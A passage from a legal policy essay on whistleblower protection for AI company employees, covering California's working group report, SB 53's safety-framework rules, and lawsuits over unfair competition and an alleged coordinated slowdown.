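After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In a draft report, the group recognised that an action could seriously endanger the public without breaking any law. But it seemed to suggest protecting employees who reported such actions only if the actions violated "company policies".

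Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, strongly advised against this limit. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views. They called the limit highly unusual and argued that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because every policy would give employees more to report. A company with no policy on testing could punish anyone who complained about its testing. Bullock and Arnold recommended protecting employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger", whatever the company's policies are. They noted that a federal railway law already protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions.

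Their argument is convincing. If protection depends on a promise, employees at the most careful companies get the most protection, while those at the most reckless companies, who probably have more to report, get the least. SB 53 as California enacted it partly avoids this, because it protects some warnings of catastrophic danger even when the company has kept every promise.

SB 53 may still give developers a reason, though a weaker one, to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED. Competition could explain this just as well as a desire to avoid legal liability.

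Companies also have reasons to make promises. Customers and investors may want them, and a large developer has to publish something about each of SB 53's ten subjects. But it can satisfy the law with very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar, since a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

Legislators could raise that minimum by specifying what a framework must contain. OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). One expert suggested that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. Even if that is OpenAI's motive, a legal minimum for testing would stop companies from avoiding violations by promising less.

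### Guessing what a court will decide

A company can't escape a general law by promising less. The duty not to create a public nuisance, for example, applies whatever the company's framework contains. General laws are harder for employees to apply, though, because they are vague. An employee can see that two weeks is less than the eight a company promised, but can't easily tell whether a practice is "unfair" until a court has ruled on something similar.

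Judges will probably be reluctant to let employees rely on the broadest readings of these laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law alone. They argue that the companies don't understand their most advanced systems, have no reliable way to control them, and "must be stopped". If it were reasonable to believe that developing frontier AI is itself an unfair business practice, section 1102.5 would protect almost every warning about it, including the one in case C. The section would then work much like a law that protects any report of danger, though the legislature wrote it to require a violation.

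General laws can also make caution look illegal. Lau and colleagues report that in September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Of the two complaints, one alleges that the companies broke the law by developing AI and the other that they broke it by agreeing to slow down. The courts may take years to decide who is right, but the employee in case A has only until the release to act.
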